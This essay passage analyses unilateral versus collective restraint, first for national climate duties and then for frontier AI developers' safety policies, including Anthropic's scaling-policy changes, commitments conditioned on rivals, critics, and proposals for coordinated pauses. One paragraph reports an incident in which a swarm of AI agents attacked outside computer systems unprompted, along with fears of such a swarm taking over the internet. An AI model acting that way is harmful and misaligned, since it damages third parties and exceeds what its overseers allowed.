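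The judgment does not require the Netherlands to make up for cuts that other states fail to make. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that the Convention must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and that governments and parliaments should normally decide how to divide the effort. Judges may intervene only in clear-cut cases, and only to enforce a state's minimum fair share. This case was clear enough because the parties to the climate treaties had repeatedly endorsed cuts of 25 to 40 per cent for developed countries, and the Dutch government had not explained why 20 per cent would be enough.

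It is easy to calculate fair shares in a way that rewards delay. Suppose two countries each emitted 10 tonnes per person in 2010, and by 2025 one has cut to 6 tonnes while the other still emits 10. If a court now lets each cut its emissions in a straight line to zero by 2045, the first may emit another 60 tonnes per person and the second another 100. Utrecht University's *Countries’ carbon budget math is broken* describes a 2025 study by Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues that found this kind of bias in earlier assessments. They propose basing every country's allowance immediately on its past emissions and its capacity to act. Rich countries with high emissions could not make all the required cuts at home, so they would also have to pay for cuts elsewhere. The method would remove one of the risks of going first that worry Maltais.

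In July 2025 the International Court of Justice answered similar questions for all states, at the request of the UN General Assembly. Its advisory opinion is not itself binding, but it sets out what the court takes the binding law to be. UNRIC's *Climate* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous. They found that customary law, which applies even to states outside the climate treaties, obliges every state to work to prevent significant harm to the climate. An activity can fall under this duty even if its effect is insignificant in isolation. A state cannot escape responsibility just because many others have contributed, since scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions. The court accepted that establishing how much harm one state's breach has caused may be harder.

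The duty requires a state to take the measures within its power, but not to guarantee an outcome that also depends on others. A state is responsible if it fails to take those measures, but not merely because the climate gets worse. The court called this standard stringent and said that it varies with each state's capabilities. A powerful state must therefore use its greater means.

The court also affirmed a customary duty to co-operate to protect the environment. In the United Nations text, it links this duty to the prevention of harm because uncoordinated efforts by individual states "may not lead to a meaningful result". States may choose how they co-operate, such as by providing money or sharing technology, so long as they act diligently and in good faith. A state that refused all co-operation would breach this duty even if it cut its own emissions deeply. If a state negotiated sincerely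 but made no serious effort to control its emissions, it would still breach the duty to prevent harm.

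## How have AI developers answered the question?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and leaders of several of them warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put in writing which precautions it will take on its own and which it thinks the whole industry should take. It has also explained why it will not promise to take the industry-wide precautions alone.

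### A promise with a footnote

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Stricter safeguards would apply once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If those safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause. This was a promise of unilateral restraint, because the required safeguards did not depend on what other developers did.

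Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the United States government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional.

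Anthropic also hoped that other companies would follow its example, and to some extent they did. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted such frameworks, and say that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is fairly good evidence that going first can help create a scheme. But publishing a framework costs little, so the fact that rivals did it does not show that they would have matched an expensive pause.

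### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever other companies do. It will promote the recommendations by setting an example, solving technical problems and advocating policy, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

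The two lists differ most for AI that could do the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic's own plans at that level include ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Anthropic says each developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and that nobody, including a hostile state or the company's own chief executive, will become significantly more able to cause one by using or stealing them.

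Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem.

1. The overall risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace.
3. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. So a lone pause could make the world less safe, and a developer should not commit itself to one regardless of what others do.

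The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic gives two further reasons. First, its models do so well on quick tests of biological knowledge that it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The evidence does not show that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, a single company may be unable to put some safeguards in place. The research organisation RAND has described a standard of security against the most capable state hackers, and says that no one can currently meet it.

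In the terms used for climate change, the recommendations describe a fair scheme, and Anthropic accepts a promotional duty to bring it about and a limited duty of restraint in the meantime. It rejects a full mimicking duty to act as if the scheme already existed. Johnson took a similar position in 2011. The four steps support only the refusal to make a binding promise, since a company that has made no such promise can still decide to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

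### Three commitments about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes an appendix with three conditional commitments. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

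- *Anthropic in the lead.* Suppose Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *Competitors have strong safety measures.* Suppose Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
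- *General upleveling.* Suppose Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match that standard, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Under the first commitment, Anthropic would use the time its lead gives it to work on safety, which it can do without letting a less careful rival get ahead. But the lead may be short. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

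The second commitment does not apply if even one rival is careless. If there are four rivals and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is about 41 per cent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they do. If every developer made the same promise, all of them could keep it while none contained the risk, just as Regan's Whiff and Poof could both obey a rule to push only if the other pushes without either pushing.

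So neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the case that worries Anthropic most. For other cases, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made some safeguards depend on what their rivals did. Under the Preparedness Framework it adopted in April 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It first had to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

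Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework called the safety of advanced AI a global public good. It recommended certain safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some companies used them, and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. DeepMind had drawn much of the distinction that Anthropic would draw a year later.

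| Policy | Starting point | What rivals' conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Full safeguards | It may lower them if a rival is careless |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | It may lower them if a rival is careless, but must stay more protective than that rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Recommended safeguards | It may not adopt some of them unless others do |
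| Anthropic, since February 2026 | More modest safeguards | It adds more if all its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's clause limits how far the company can lower its safety standards in response to a careless rival, though a limit just above a very low standard offers little protection. OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

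The starting point matters most when Anthropic has too little evidence to tell what its rivals are doing. Its old policy required restraint in that case, because Anthropic needed grounds for thinking a rival careless before it could relax its safeguards. The new policy leaves it free to go ahead, because the second commitment binds it only if it has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful.

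### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it for reasons beyond the official argument. He thinks the old promise was a mistake even apart from competition, because it put people at Anthropic under pressure to understate danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop work, perhaps for years. He does not think staff gave in to this pressure, but he would rather they could report a high risk without triggering a penalty. He also found that staff worked harder towards ambitious goals they could reach than towards goals that looked impossible.

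Karnofsky doubts that the race to build powerful AI is a coordination problem or resembles a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than an invitation to pause too. If a rival would rather have a chance to win than see everyone slow down, an offer to slow down if it does the same cannot persuade it, so a scheme would have to compel or pay it to take part.

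This is a plausible account of some rivals, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy. If it is right, the second commitment will rarely apply, and setting an example will not win over the companies that matter most. Law would be the remaining solution, and Anthropic's political work would matter more than its restraint or its conditional promises. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He thinks the companies cannot keep the risk low voluntarily, and he sees the commitments about competitors mostly as a way to signal intentions.

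He does not rule out a unilateral pause, which might be the best way to raise the alarm if there were strong evidence of danger and politicians were ready to listen. But there may be a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that a company that paused during this period would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company that is winning a race is more credible when it proposes a draw. Since he cannot specify the right conditions in advance, he opposes committing to a pause.

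The last point is weaker than the others. A commitment is useful mainly because it binds a company when continuing is most tempting. If Anthropic decides only when the time comes, the people deciding will have a lot of money at stake. Karnofsky could reply that a badly drafted promise would lead to the wrong pause and then be abandoned. That is a reason to draft narrow conditions with outside help, and perhaps to let someone else judge whether Anthropic has met them.

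### The critics

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They say Anthropic could keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep it and invoke the footnote, or drop it openly, and they think the last option is best. They also value the new reports on overall risk, which cover models that only Anthropic's staff use.

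But their concerns are substantial. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A pause would have credibly signaled danger, whereas a report that admits the danger and justifies going ahead will get less attention. Other companies may copy the retreat but not the new reports. Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. Finally, if only regulation can solve the problem, by Anthropic's own logic it should campaign harder than it has. This last criticism is hard to answer given Karnofsky's doubts about coordination.

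The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the company for announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, making later coordination harder both between companies and with governments. This matters for a promotional duty because a conditional commitment is useful only if others expect the promiser to keep it, and a company that has replaced one promise will find it harder to win trust for the next.

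The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Another signer, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but are "driving the race" in private (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026).

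Anthropic announced the February change and explained it at length, so "quietly" is unfair. Some of the signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, but they all object to a gap between words and conduct, and there is evidence for one. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in its share prospectus, Anthropic described a "virtuous cycle", in which each Claude model helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Anthropic has also warned that this same process is dangerous.

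### Attempts to build a scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which has five steps.

1. Developers or outside experts test advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the danger and put safeguards in place.
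5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety standards.

Companies could adopt this scheme voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, or appoint one auditor to test all their models. A government could also require it. Under the scheme, a company that finds a danger loses much less ground to competitors, because a failed test stops everyone. This also addresses Karnofsky's worry that companies have a reason to understate risk, though each would still lose time and money by reporting a failure.

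Competition law is an obstacle to the signed agreement. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to train or sell new models could be such an agreement. Good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' association that forbade competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969, for example, the American government accused the large carmakers of agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls.

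These limits restrict private agreements far more than campaigning. American law generally allows competitors to petition the government together, even for a rule that would restrict competition between them, so a company that cannot lawfully agree with its rivals to stop can still ask legislators to make them all stop. A government could also authorise a pause.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company thought a pause by one developer would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. In its view, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories and rules for starting, ending and overseeing it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that month that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately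 set the rules.

A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September, Amodei took up its name in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise be an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. This was a sensible place to begin because evaluators inside each company could supply the evidence that conditional commitments require.

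On 30 November Amodei announced further steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as humans intend). After training each model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it in research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Within hours, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Anthropic's example had at least prompted a reply, though proposing limits is a much smaller sacrifice for a rival than delaying a model.

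### Is a leading developer too small to matter?

Johnson's argument against isolated restraint does not cover a user large enough to do the damage alone, and a leading AI developer appears to be one. In September Amodei discussed an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If one company's system could do this, the company's restraint would remove a danger it poses by itself, rather than a tiny part of a collective one.

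Another part of Johnson's argument fits AI better than it fits carbon dioxide, because when one developer cuts back, its customers, researchers and investors can move to rivals. Anthropic also claims that the remaining companies would become more dangerous without its research and example. How much one developer reduces the total risk by stopping depends on these effects. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given period. The total risk is 9.6 per cent. The table shows what it would be if one developer stopped entirely.

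| Risk from each of the other four | Total risk after one stops |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 7.8% |
| 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 11.5% |

If one developer stops and the others do not change, the total risk falls by almost a fifth. Stopping is counterproductive only if it raises the risk from each of the others by more than a quarter. A safer company has a better case for carrying on. If the developer that stops had a risk of only 1 per cent, the total would start at 8.7 per cent, and raising the risk from each of the others from 2 to about 2.25 per cent would cancel the benefit.

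Nobody has measured how rivals would respond if one company paused, and they might become less dangerous. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, other companies take more interest in that practice. But he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to lead by example encourages others to race too. If he is right, stopping would reduce both the risk from the company itself and the risk from the rivals it encourages. The collective-action argument is therefore a reason to estimate the effects of a pause rather than assume they are bad.

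The calculation also treats stopping as all or nothing. A developer with a three-month lead could spend six weeks of it on safety and still be ahead.

### Can advocacy stand in for restraint?

Anthropic's campaign has been more than token. According to UA.News, the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one he proposes, which would leave Anthropic exposed to more regulation.

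Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* casts doubt on the delay by pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic could see the original training date, and that new Claude models still went on sale in September and November. It concedes that Anthropic mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but rivals cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Embedded evaluators could help by publicly confirming the dates.

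The allegation about lobbying is more serious. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that published the November statement, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Johnson condemned even ordinary companies for opposing rules that would bind everyone. A duty to promote a collective safety scheme allows a developer to object to a clause that would not work, but not to weaken a rule because it is expensive. Judging the accusation would require examining how each amendment Anthropic sought would affect safety.

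Even sincere advocacy may not be enough, because Anthropic is adding to the danger it campaigns against. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, an independent research group, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Kahn's interim duty of restraint applies when a scheme would come too late, and a federal law may well come too late if Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is right.

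Anthropic can answer that building advanced models is part of how it promotes a scheme, since the work gives it evidence, influence and the ability to test safeguards. But as with the summit flight of Cripps's campaigner, this excuses only what promoting the scheme requires. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being the leader, though less effectively. So the need for influence may justify staying close to the frontier, but it gives a much weaker reason to advance it.

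With its 14-day wait, Anthropic acts only partly as if its preferred scheme existed. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is about a sixth to a quarter of what it would have the law require. Competition may justify the difference, but a company that gives this reason should be willing to wait longer whenever its lead allows, and should support the full period when a bill to require it comes to a vote.
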